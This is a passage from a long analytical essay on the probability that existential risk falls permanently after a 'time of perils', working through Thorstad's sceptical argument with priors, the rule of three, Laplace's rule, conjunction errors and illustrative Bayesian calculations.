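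The critic then noticed that a hazard of about 1/N in century N would be enough to make the expected value infinite. With that hazard, the chance of surviving N centuries shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the chance of dying out in exactly the Nth century shrinks in proportion to 1/N². If a future of N centuries is worth at least N units, the expected value is at least a sum of terms proportional to 1/N, which grows without limit. This result doesn't require anyone to assume an absurdly low hazard. The critic retracted the objection but kept separate doubts about letting small chances of high stakes govern decisions.

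The retraction was right about the infinite sum, but a hazard "falling as 1/N" can describe very different futures. In Ord's analysis, if the chance of survival shrinks as 1/N^c, the expected duration is infinite only if c is at most 1. The table compares three such curves, each with a hazard that starts at 20%, with a time of perils in which the hazard is 20% for three centuries and one in 50,000 after that.

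| Hazard in century N | Chance of lasting a million years | Expected centuries, counting only the next billion years | Expected centuries without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/(N + 9) | 1 in 1.4 million | 8 | 8 |
| 1/(N + 4) | 1 in 2,500 | 58 | Infinite |
| 0.5/(N + 1.5) | 1 in 75 | about 8,400 | Infinite |
| 20% for three centuries, then 1 in 50,000 | 42% | about 25,600 | about 25,600 |

On the second curve, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within four centuries. The expected duration is infinite, but the next billion years contribute only 58 centuries to it. The rest comes from tiny chances of lasting far longer, and Ord warns that such averages depend entirely on durations for which there is no evidence. If the far future is finite, or if something unforeseen cuts off the longest futures, the advantage disappears. It could return if later centuries were worth much more than early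 ones, for example because the population had grown enormously.

Eventual extinction is also certain on all three falling curves, because the hazards on each curve add up to infinity. A 1/N hazard therefore gives some people a reason to think the future is valuable in expectation, but not to believe in existential security.

### Real falls

Selection and learning can make a falling hazard ordinary among survivors, but the time of perils hypothesis requires the danger itself to fall by several orders of magnitude within a few centuries. The studies of species, states and firms contain no clear example of such a fall. They don't rule one out, because averages over a large group could hide a few members that became almost perfectly safe. Ord points out that one could tell the difference by inspecting each member or repeating the experiment, but nobody can do either with humanity's future.

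Individual organisms are a closer match. Many insects, frogs and grasses are in most danger when young, and humans are too for a short time. In the United States, two or three newborns in a thousand die on their first day. A ten-year-old's chance of dying on a given day is several thousand times lower, at about three in ten million. Part of the difference is selection, because many of the babies who die were born very early or with serious defects. But birth is also dangerous for healthy babies, and they are safer once it is over.

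A defender of the hypothesis could say that humanity is going through a similar transition. But babies' bodies evolved through countless earlier births, many of them fatal, and no earlier humanity has gone through this transition and left its descendants better prepared. A child's safety is also temporary, since the risk of death starts to rise again in adolescence and doubles every six or seven years in later life.

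## Turn the count into a probability

The harms, species, states and firms counted so far include no clear case of a fall as deep and lasting as the strong version of the hypothesis requires. Such a fall could still happen, and how unlikely the record makes it depends mainly on how many cases have been counted.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. The formula follows in three steps:

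1. If the outcome has probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of n cases is (1 − p)^n.
2. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If p were above this limit, the chance of n failures and no successes would be less than one in twenty. The table gives exact limits for the smaller samples.

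| Independent cases, none a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The first row covers the harms counted earlier except smallpox, which could still pass. A researcher might collect fifty or a hundred histories of harms that rose. If none contained a deep and lasting fall, the limit would be between 3% and 6%. Supporting Thorstad's figure of less than one in a million this way would take about three million histories.

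The sample is also hard to enlarge. Daepp and colleagues had records of more than 25,000 companies, which would give a limit of about one in 8,000 if each counted as a failure. But nobody can observe a single company's hazard, so we don't know that all 25,000 failed to become permanently safe. Splitting a case into parts doesn't help either. If malaria returns to 300 districts because one donor stopped paying for insecticide, that is closer to one case than to 300.

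### What the prior contributes

The limit of 3/n leaves open how likely the values below it are, so to get a credence we need a prior over p, the unknown frequency of success. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under his rule of succession, the chance of success in the next case, after n failures and no successes, is 1/(n + 2). A popular alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and makes the chance 1/(2n + 2). After 50 failures, the chance is 1.9% under Laplace's rule and 1.0% under the Jeffreys prior.

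Both belong to the beta family of priors, which have two parameters, a and b. After n failures the chance of success in the next case is

a/(a + b + n)

Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5. Using a prior with larger parameters is like having already seen *a* successes in *a* + *b* cases.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when the record contains no successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray dye that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, which it would be odd to ignore. If the prior has the old dye's rate as its average and counts for only 28 patients' worth of data, the 95% limit falls to 0.11% and the chance that the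 next patient reacts is 0.022%. So a small sample can support a very low probability, as long as evidence like the old dye's record justifies the prior.

Getting from 50 failures to a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent fall takes a much more extreme prior. With a = 1, b must be about a million, which is like having already seen a million harms rise and none fall for good. Setting a and b both to about 0.00005 also works, but it means being nearly certain from the start that harms of this kind either practically always fall for good or practically never do. The first few failures would then be enough to conclude that they practically never do. Someone may have reasons for either prior, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the fifty cases.

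Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the false-alarm rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disease, while their own estimate of the rate gives about 5%. The upper limit overstated the risk of a false alarm and so understated the risk of disease. Similarly, a sceptic who uses 3/n as the credence in a permanent fall may seem generous to the hypothesis, but if the decision is how much to spend on reducing risk, that generous figure also favours spending more.

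### How long a fall lasts

How we treat an unknown rate matters even more for permanence. Suppose a harm has fallen and then stayed low for 100 centuries. We want to know the chance that it stays low for the next 10,000 centuries (a million years).

If the chance of a relapse is exactly 1% in every century, the answer is about 2 in 10^44, as in the earlier example of upkeep that might lapse. Laplace's rule gives a very different answer. After 100 safe centuries, it puts the chance that the next one is safe at 101/102. If that century is safe too, the chance for the following one is 102/103, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels:

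101/102 × 102/103 × … × 10,100/10,101 = 101/10,101

This is about 1%. Both calculations give a 99% chance that the next century is safe, but their probabilities for the next million years differ by almost 42 orders of magnitude.

The gap arises because Laplace's rule treats the relapse rate as unknown. After 100 safe centuries, there is still about a 1% chance that the rate is below one in 10,000 per century, and a harm with such a low rate has a better than one in three chance of staying down for the million years. Relapse rates below 3 in 10,000 account for about 95% of the final probability. Fixing the rate at 1% rules them out, so even 5,000 more safe centuries would not change the estimated chance of relapse in the 5,001st.

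A prior that excludes rates near zero makes this visible. If all rates above some minimum q are equally likely, and lower rates are impossible, the answer becomes

101/10,101 × (1 − q)^10,000

The table compares several treatments of the same record.

| Relapse rate per century | Chance of 10,000 more centuries without a relapse |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 2 in 10^44 |
| Unknown, but at least 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
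| Unknown, but at least 1 in 10,000 | 0.37% |
| Unknown, all values equally likely (Laplace) | 1.0% |
| Unknown, Jeffreys prior | 10% |
| 1% prior credence that relapse is impossible, otherwise Laplace | 51% |

In the last row, 100 safe centuries raise the credence that relapse is impossible from 1% to just over 50%, because a run that long would be unlikely if relapse were possible.

So we can't tell from the record alone whether the probability is near zero or about even. To choose between the rows, we have to look at what keeps the harm down. As with smallpox and malaria, a very low relapse rate is much more believable if the source of the harm is gone than if people have to keep controlling it.

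Existential risk is a worse case than this example, because the fall has not happened and there are no safe centuries to count. Laplace's rule then gives the floor a chance of 1/10,001 of lasting 10,000 centuries. If we count in years instead, the chance of a million safe years is 1/1,000,001, which is Thorstad's one in a million. Changing the unit makes the probability about 100 times smaller. With 100 centuries of data, it would have made almost no difference.

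### Multiplying the parts of a story

Another way to get a tiny prior is to break the hypothesis into parts and multiply their probabilities. The strong version has four parts: the hazard is high now, it falls quickly, it falls far, and it stays low for a long time. Thorstad does not multiply the four together, but a reader easily might. If each part has a probability of 10%, the product is one in 10,000, and two more parts at 10% would make it one in a million.

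Multiplying is right only if each probability assumes that the earlier parts are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard has a 20% chance of falling at least tenfold, and that each time it has fallen tenfold it has a 50% chance of falling tenfold again. The chance that it falls at least ten-thousandfold is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The chances of falls of at least ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand times are 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives one in 40,000, which is a thousand times too low, because each larger fall already includes the smaller ones.

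Other parts are related because they could have a common cause. A technology that made every engineered disease easy to stop would make a fall quick, deep and lasting. The claims that each of 10,000 future centuries is safe could also have a common cause, but the calculation that produced 2 in 10^44 gave each claim a 99% probability and treated them as independent.

The parts can also be negatively correlated. If the hazard is high now because destructive technology is cheap and nobody can uninvent it, a high present hazard makes a low future one less likely, and the probability that all the parts hold is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. Using a rule-of-three limit for each part doesn't help either. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism, so the result is no longer a 95% limit.

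### The time of carols

Thorstad's argument that low probabilities are everywhere relies on dividing credence among rival stories about the future. He introduces it in *Epistemics (Part 10)* with what he calls the naming game. Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in a God who might reward belief infinitely. The traditional objection is that you can just as easily name a god who punishes believers, and another who punishes only believers who aren't called Carol. In the same way, Thorstad can name the time of carols, or a time of Carol, in which a dictator of that name tortures every living being. The right answer is that both stories are implausible, and it would be silly to respond by naming a kind dictator called Darryl instead. Thorstad wants people to compare the time of perils with its rivals on the same terms.

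Chappell replied that carol scenarios are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another participant in the discussion argued that the time of carols is far more specific. Existential risk could be high for a while and then very low in many different ways, but the time of carols requires everyone to be tied up and made to listen to one kind of music. The participant compared predicting cars on Mars in 2120 with predicting a crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol. The participant also appealed to human aims, as in the argument discussed earlier, since people have reason to seek safety but not compulsory carols.

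These replies rebut the comparison, and Thorstad could accept them, since he chose an absurd example on purpose. They show that the time of perils hypothesis deserves a credence far above 10^-100, but not that it deserves 1%. The same participant thought ultra-low figures were probably wrong, but found the subject extremely hard to assess.

### Dividing credence among curves

If we gave every possible future an equal probability to avoid judging which are plausible, the answer would depend on how we divided up the futures. A simple example is the claim that the hazard will be low in every century from the fourth to the tenth from now.

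| How one divides the next ten centuries | Number of possibilities | Share in which the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, or it is not | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| High or low hazard in each century | 1,024 | 1 in 128 |
| Ten levels of hazard in each century | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten levels of hazard in each decade | 10^100 | 1 in 10^70 |

With the finer divisions, giving all these curves equal probability means that the hazard in one period gives no information about the next, as if it were set by a new roll of a die each decade. Real quantities rarely behave like this. In the forecasting contests described earlier, each value usually depended strongly on the one before.

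On the second row, equal shares also give one in 128 to the opposite claim, that the hazard is high in all of the last seven centuries. A person who dismisses permanent safety because its probability is so low must therefore dismiss permanent danger as well, and expect the hazard to move between high and low. That would still suit Thorstad, since repeated returns to a high hazard leave humanity with a short future, but he would have to argue that the hazard moves this way.

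The scale matters as much as the number of pieces. Suppose the floor could be anywhere between one in a billion and 20% per century. If equal ranges of probability get equal credence, the chance that the floor is at most one in 50,000 is about one in 10,000. If each order of magnitude gets equal credence, that chance is 52%. Orders of magnitude seem more natural because hazards come in very different sizes, but choosing the scale for that reason already relies on an opinion about hazards.

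This also affects who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad puts it on the defenders of a strong claim because he takes the claim's default probability to be trivial. Chappell answers that people disagree about which claims are strong and implausible, and that nobody can treat their own priors as the default and demand that others justify theirs. The table supports Chappell on this point, because a claim has no default probability until somebody has chosen a division.

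### Penalising complicated curves

One response is to give simple curves more credence than complicated ones. A standard way to do this is to halve a hypothesis's credence for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. A curve's description has to be about 20 digits longer than its simplest rival's for its credence to be a millionth as large.

A permanent fall probably doesn't need that many extra digits. The simplest rival hypothesis is a constant hazard. Describing a single drop instead might take four extra binary digits to say that there is one drop, three to choose among eight possible dates, and three to choose among eight possible floors. Those ten digits reduce the credence by a factor of about a thousand. These numbers are invented, and a different way of writing descriptions would change them, but a penalty of a thousand is much smaller than one of a million or a billion.

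On this approach, permanence barely lowers the prior, because "and stays there" is a short description however long risk stays low. A curve that relapses in the 412th century and again in the 3,077th takes longer to describe. But a curve with relapses at random intervals needs only one extra number, the relapse rate, so a preference for simplicity gives no strong reason to rule out relapses. That preference is a reason to avoid extremely low priors for a permanent fall, but it gives the hypothesis little positive support.

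### Is this the most influential time?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about a related claim. In 2011 Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, a dangerous and decisive period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. William MacAskill doubted this in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He calls a time influential if someone who wants to improve the long-run future could do a lot of good by spending resources directly then, instead of investing them for later. He thinks two views would make the present the most influential time. One is the time of perils, and the other is that people will soon be able to fix their values in place for ever, for example through advanced AI.

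MacAskill's prior was uniform over time. If the last stars form in about a trillion years, and civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, it can expect to last at least a million centuries. Exactly one century is the most influential, so the prior probability that it is ours is one in a million. Even if only the first tenth of history could contain it, the prior is one in 100,000. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) applies the same idea to people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

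Ord replied that the prior should favour early times. An existential catastrophe or a permanent choice of values can happen only once, so an early one prevents any later one. Ord uses Laplace's rule or the Jeffreys prior for such events. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without one, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in 2,000 under Laplace's rule or one in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior. He prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figures to about 5% and 2.5%. These are thousands of times higher than MacAskill's prior, and neither philosopher had yet considered evidence about nuclear weapons or AI.

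MacAskill objects that Ord's figure depends heavily on the reference class, since one could start counting from the first farmers, the first humans or the first mammals. The method can also give inconsistent probabilities. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but Laplace's rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4. MacAskill also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "strongest", and nobody should think that the first human had a 50% chance of being the strongest ever.

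Ord agrees about strength. He would use his prior only if one event can rule out later ones, or if nobody knows how many people there will be. He also objects that the uniform prior makes extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the dangers. Ord has the better argument here, since the possibility of dying out is what makes early centuries different, but this doesn't justify his exact figures. Another participant averaged over simple curves for how influence might change over time, and put the chance that the peak comes in the next ten centuries at 1%, or 2% after allowing for causes coming before their effects.

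Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found another problem, which is that MacAskill's claim assumes an enormous number of people will live in the future. If we knew that, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, but Parfit thought this time was critical because humanity might not survive. Mogensen therefore replaces the assumption with a large *expected* population. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. The prior that we are among the most influential million is then the average of 1/N, written E(1/N), not 1/E(N).

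1/E(N) and E(1/N) can differ greatly. If N is equally likely to be 1 or a million, E(N) is about 500,000 and 1/E(N) is about one in 500,000, but E(1/N) is about one half. With a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, E(1/N) is at least 0.1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. MacAskill can answer that he means the conjunction of great influence and an enormous future, as he made clear in a correction to his 2019 post. Short futures don't count toward that conjunction, but as Mogensen notes, it is no longer quite Parfit's claim.

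The same choice of prior arises for the date of a permanent fall. Suppose a fall will happen at some point in the next 10,000 centuries if humanity survives. With a uniform prior, the chance that it happens in the next three is 0.03%. With Laplace's rule and one century of danger so far, the chance that the danger ends within three more centuries is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Ord's reason for favouring early times does not automatically apply here, because a period of danger need not end with any particular kind of event. Neither figure covers how low the hazard falls or how long it stays low. Still, the choice of prior for the date alone can change the probability by a factor of 2,000, which makes it hard to be confident in any prior below one in a million.

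### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every very small probability in this section depends on an argument, and arguments can be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what this means for calculations of catastrophic risk. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. The argument gives only P(X | A), while the probability we want is

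P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the probability of the disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

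A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. Experts also make mistakes about the underlying science. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

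Particle physics provides a closer example. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started a new collider, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth by creating strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed anything else. They repaired the argument and still found a very low risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the larger collider in Geneva. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a final credence that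 low.

Suppose a base-rate argument puts the probability of a permanent fall at one in a million, the argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and someone who rejected it would put the probability at 1%. The formula then gives a total of about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the argument's own result. The total stays near one in a million only if the chance of a flaw multiplied by the credence given a flaw is also about one in a million or less. A 10% chance of a flaw is not excessive, given how much the argument's result changed with the time unit, the division of futures and the treatment of low relapse rates.

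The possibility that an argument is wrong doesn't always justify a much higher probability. People rightly give a lottery ticket one chance in ten million, even though their reasons could be wrong. If the lottery turned out to be unfair, there would still be no reason to think that it favoured this particular ticket, so P(X | not-A) is also tiny. Similarly, if Thorstad's argument against the time of carols had a flaw, there would still be no reason to expect a time of carols. A flaw in the argument against a permanent fall would probably be different, such as the omission of something that will lower the hazard. The hypothesis would then deserve a probability much higher than one in a million.

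A sceptic can reduce the effect of possible errors by giving several independent arguments, so that all of them would have to fail together. Ord and colleagues praise the safety analysis of the Geneva collider for doing this. Its arguments are that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so would already have proved harmless, and that dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The ways of reaching a tiny prior for a permanent fall are less independent than they look, because fixing the relapse rate, multiplying probabilities across centuries and dividing credence equally among curves all assume that one century's safety is no evidence about the next.

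The possibility of error also weakens the case for the hypothesis. MacAskill compares believing that one lives at the most influential time to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally improbable from a shuffled pack, but a perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who reaches an extraordinary conclusion about the present should suspect the reasoning behind it. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in ancient China, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If an argument for a permanent fall had even a 1% chance of looking this convincing when the hypothesis is false, its Bayes factor could not exceed 100.

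## Allow for the rise in risk that is already granted

Thorstad's figure of less than one in a million applies to the whole curve, including the recent rise in existential risk. But his opponents already believe that the risk was low for most of human history and is high now, and he grants this for the sake of argument. They disagree only about what happens next, so the relevant base rate is the share of rises that end in a deep and lasting fall. That share can be much larger than the share of all curves that contain both a rise and a fall. Similarly, a random person is very unlikely to catch pneumonia this week and recover from it, but someone who already has pneumonia is likely to recover.

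### Four hypotheses

In the discussion under Thorstad's 2022 post, the participant who compared humanity with a patient also made this argument directly. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk cannot have been very high in the past, while Ord and others give reasons to think that it may be very high this century. The participant listed four views of what this implies about the risk a thousand years from now:

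1. The risk is not high this century, and the evidence of new dangers should not change anyone's mind.
2. The risk has always been high, and will stay high until humanity dies out.
3. The risk was low, has risen, and will stay high.
4. The risk was low, has risen, and will become low again.

The participant ruled out the first hypothesis because Thorstad's argument is about people who accept a high present risk, and added that it would be "pretty wild" to ignore the evidence. The second hypothesis requires extraordinary luck, because at a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving its first 2,000 centuries would have been about one in 10^194. There also seem to have been few near misses before 1900, though a species in constant danger should have had many.

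That leaves the third hypothesis, that risk is high now and stays high, and the fourth, that it is high now and low later. The participant saw no reason to think the third much more probable than the fourth, and wanted a strong argument for it before giving the fourth less than 10%, let alone less than one in 100,000. Almost all of what makes the fourth surprising is that risk is high now, which people in this debate have already accepted. So a tiny credence in a later fall requires good arguments that the danger will continue, not just a lack of good arguments for a fall.

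The point about surprise is correct. If the probability of the whole curve is one in a million and that of the rise alone is one in 100,000, the probability of the fall given the rise is 10%. But the participant's 10% depends on treating the third and fourth hypotheses as roughly equal, and whether they get equal shares depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The 10% also applies only to people who are sure that the risk is high now. Someone who is 50% sure should halve it to 5%, because the fourth hypothesis includes a high present risk.

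### What might follow a rise

A critic in the same discussion replied that a short period of danger followed by very low risk is only a fraction of the fourth hypothesis. That hypothesis also includes a period of danger lasting 5,000 years, and a fall that stops at 1% a century. It even includes some of the curves with several dangerous periods that Muñoz Morán models in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the technical report behind Rethink Priorities' great filters hypothesis. Even if the third and fourth hypotheses were equally probable, the odds against a quick, deep and lasting fall could be much worse than ten to one.

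The critic also thought that the third hypothesis could easily be much more probable than the fourth, because many kinds of curve lead to it:

- A steady trend keeps going in one direction, so a risk that has risen stays up. If technology drives the risk and keeps advancing, the trend could look like this.
- A regular oscillation comes back up after every fall. The long quiet past suggests that the swings are slow, in which case the present high phase could last for a very long time.
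- A random walk, which changes by an unpredictable amount at each step, is as likely to go up as down and has no reason to settle near zero.
- If large changes are sudden and rare, the latest one has probably set the level for a long time to come.

The critic's case is strongest if large jumps in risk are rare. If one has happened in 2,000 centuries, and jumps continue at that rate, the chance of another in the next three centuries is only about 0.15%. But this figure assumes that technology has not changed how often the risk jumps, and nearly all of those 2,000 centuries passed before modern science. If we count only the period since 1945, one jump has happened in less than a century, and another within three centuries would be no surprise, though it could also raise the risk.

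Even if the hazard follows a random walk, it has some chance of staying down for a very long time. Suppose the hazard is multiplied or divided by a random factor each century, with rises and falls equally likely. The chance that it stays below its starting level for all of the next n centuries is about 1/√(πn), whatever the typical size of the steps. For 10,000 centuries, this is about one in 180, vastly higher than with a fixed 1% chance of relapse per century.

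The hazard also has to reach the floor first. If the steps have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance that it falls ten-thousandfold within three centuries and then stays down for a million years is about one in 10,000. The model can't be taken literally, because over a million years such a walk would typically move the hazard by about a hundred orders of magnitude. But it is one of the critic's examples of a curve that favours continued danger, and it gives the fall a probability a hundred times higher than one in a million. The critic also expected technology to reach an upper limit eventually, which would probably make even a random walk settle.

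Another participant asked whether oscillations could lead to safety if they became smaller over time. The critic answered that the average has to fall, since small swings around a high average are still deadly. The participant then described a risk that is usually 0.001% a century and sometimes jumps to 1%, with the jumps shrinking so quickly that the total risk over all time stays below 100%. (The usual level would have to keep falling too.) The critic agreed that a curve could look like this, but called it a "transient deviation" rather than an oscillation. Such a curve is a version of the fourth hypothesis, so it is still unclear how much credence to give that hypothesis.

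The person who proposed the four hypotheses accepted that leaving out oscillations was "a pretty large mistake", but doubted that priors alone could justify extreme confidence and suggested that "maybe you can buy 1-3 9s". One nine means 90% confidence that there will be no permanent fall, two mean 99%, and three mean 99.9%. The credence in a permanent fall would then be between 0.1% and 10%, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times higher than one in a million.

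The critic did not defend a tiny number either. The critic thought that a mixture of random walks and movements towards some uncertain long-run level would probably not give an overwhelmingly low credence to a short, sharp period of danger. The critic also doubted the exercise was worth much, because it ignores the details of technology, which causes most of the risk. Neither of them calculated anything, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the range from 0.1% to 10%.

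### A worked example

A calculation with explicit weights shows which judgements matter. All the weights below are invented. There are four families of curves:

- Steady: the hazard stays low and never changes much.
- Lasting rise: the hazard rises to 20% per century and stays there.
- Swings: after the rise, the hazard is 20% in half of all centuries and negligible in the other half, without end.
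- Rise and fall: the hazard is 20% for three centuries and then drops to a floor. Nine-tenths of this family's weight goes to a floor of 1%, and one-tenth to a floor of one in 50,000, as in the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with weights of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, which already take the quiet past into account. For each family except the steady one, suppose that the rise had one chance in 2,000 of coming this century. The strong version, with its rise now, then has a prior of 0.1% × 1/2,000, or one in two million.
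2. Grant that the hazard has just risen to 20%. This excludes the steady family. The factor of 1/2,000 is the same for all the others, so it cancels, and their weights of 5%, 4% and 1% become 50%, 40% and 10%.
3. Suppose that humanity survives ten more centuries. Multiply each weight by the chance of surviving that long on that curve, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 100% again.

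| Curve | Prior weight | Weight given the rise | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Weight after surviving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Lasting rise | 5% | 50% | 11% | 23% |
| Swings | 4% | 40% | 33% | 56% |
| Fall to 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 48% | 18% |
| Fall to one in 50,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 51% | 2.2% |

The same person can therefore give the strong version a prior of one in two million and, after granting the rise in risk, a credence of 1%. One in two million is close to Thorstad's number and 1% is the number Chappell used, so they may disagree partly because they take different things as given.

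The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the credence in the strong version at each step.

| Change | Prior, with the rise now | Given the rise | After ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 million | 1% | 2.2% |
| Steady family gets 99%, and the others a tenth of their old weights | 1 in 20 million | 1% | 2.2% |
| The rise was 100 times likelier to come this century | 1 in 20,000 | 1% | 2.2% |
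| All the weight of the swings moves to the lasting rise | 1 in 2 million | 1% | 3.5% |
| Half of the rise-and-fall weight goes to the strong version | 1 in 400,000 | 5% | 11% |
| One part in 10,000 of the rise-and-fall weight goes to the strong version | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

The second and third rows change the prior a great deal, but have no effect once the rise is granted. Moving weight from swings to a lasting rise has a small effect, and only after humanity has survived for a while. The credence after granting the rise depends mainly on the strong version's share of the weight of all the curves that rise. For that credence to be one in a million, the share has to be one in a million too. The eight harms counted earlier are far too few to support such a low figure.

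The chance that the rise comes this century does matter if it differs between families. Suppose a burst of new technology tends to produce dangerous inventions first and defences soon afterwards. A sudden rise would then be more probable on the curves with a quick fall than on the others. If it were ten times more probable on the strong version's curve, the credence in the strong version, given the rise, would be 9% instead of 1%. But this specific argument about technology would need its own evidence.

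### Survival as evidence

In the example, surviving ten more centuries lowers the credence in a lasting rise from 50% to 23% and doubles the credence in the strong version. Few civilizations would last that long at a 20% risk per century, so one that did should suspect that the danger had been smaller or had passed.

A participant in the discussion illustrated this with a basketball team that is expected to win 30% of its games. If its chance were 30% in every game, independently, it would win half of an 82-game season only about once in 10,000 seasons. Teams beat expectations much more often than that, usually because they were better than people thought. A model with a fixed 20% risk in every century likewise leaves out the possibility that the risk is lower than estimated. The same selection effect makes the estimated hazard of a firm or book fall with age, but here it shifts credence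 between whole curves.

It also affects a thought experiment from the exchange about the four hypotheses. A person goes into cryogenic sleep today and wakes up in the 41st century. Before learning anything about the new world, should this person expect it to be at least as dangerous as the 21st century? The participant who proposed the case expected most people who think the present risk is high to say no. The critic pointed out that waking up already shows humanity has survived.

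In the example, the person gives 70% credence before the sleep to curves on which the 41st century has a hazard of 20% (all of the lasting rise and half of the swings). After about twenty centuries of survival, that credence falls to 29%. The sleeper can therefore reasonably expect a safer world on waking, but mostly because people have survived to wake them. This expectation is also much weaker than in the strong version, where the sleeper's credence in a 20% hazard is about 5.5%.

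Nobody can use this evidence until humanity has survived the ten centuries, and in the example the chance of that is only 23%. If humanity survives, the credence in the strong version rises to 2.2%. If it dies out, an outside observer would lower the credence to about 0.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 1%, the starting credence. Humanity's survival since 1945 is fairly weak evidence, because at a risk of 20% a century it had an 83% chance of surviving those 81 years.

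It also takes many centuries of survival to distinguish a moderate floor from a very low one. In the example, the chance of surviving ten centuries is almost the same under both, 48% with the moderate floor and 51% with the very low one, so surviving that long hardly favours either. After a hundred centuries, credence in the strong version is 23%, and nearly all the rest is on the 1% floor. Credence in the strong version passes 99.9% only after about a thousand centuries.

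The critic asked how the selection effect changes the value of reducing risk, and guessed that it lowers that value. The other participant agreed and described an easy error to make. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two worlds, one with a 40% hazard in every century and another that is almost perfectly safe. The average hazard this century is 20%, and humanity has about a 50% chance of a very long future. After ten centuries of survival, the estimated hazard would have fallen to about 0.24%, as it might in a time of perils, even though the hazard falls in neither world. Reducing risk helps only in the dangerous world, where the future is short anyway. Nearly all of the long future is in the safe world, which has almost no risk to reduce. To avoid the error, one has to calculate the value of reducing risk in each world before averaging.

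### Three models of the next thousand years

In the worked example, the division of weight between families of curves mattered more than anything else. A 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion with more elaborate models. Sepulveda-Jimenez asks how likely human civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and calls the question deliberately ill-posed. The paper compares three structures for the hazard:

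- a time of perils model
- a Markov chain, in which civilization moves at random between stages and several dangers compete to end it
- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop

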